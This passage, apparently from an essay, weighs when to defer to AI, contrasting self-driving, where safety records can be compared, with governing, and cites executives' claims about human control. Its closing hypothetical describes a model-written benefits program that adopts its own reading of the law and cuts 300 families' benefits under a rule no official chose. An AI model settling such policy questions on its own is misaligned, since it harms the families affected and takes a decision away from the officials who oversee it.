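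Those remarks don't necessarily contradict the reply. Driving is safety-critical, and a person can want AI to drive without wanting it to write the traffic laws. Supporters of handing over more decisions often use self-driving cars as their example. It is a good example for tasks of that kind, because people agree that crashes are bad and anyone can compare the crash records of human and AI drivers on similar roads. With a long enough record, and with exceptions like those Lange proposes for deferring to AI, refusing to let the better driver drive would lead to more deaths.

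This argument doesn't extend to governing, because no record can show that a system distributes money correctly when people disagree about what "correctly" means. Even where a record exists, people may have reasons to make a decision themselves. Mills notes that Amodei also expects people to want to "stay in charge" of many decisions, even if they make worse ones. Avery makes a similar point about judges, that people may be owed more than a good result.

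Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). He competes with these executives, but his accusation raises a fair question. People's control over a product depends on whether they can find out that it was wrong and stop it in time, and a chief executive's support for human agency is not evidence that they can do either.

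The distinction between tasks and governing is harder to apply to the many systems that do some of both. A program that calculates housing benefits completes a task. But suppose it counts a lodger's income because the model that wrote it interpreted the law that way. The program then also determines who gets public money, and 300 families lose their benefit under a rule that no official chose.
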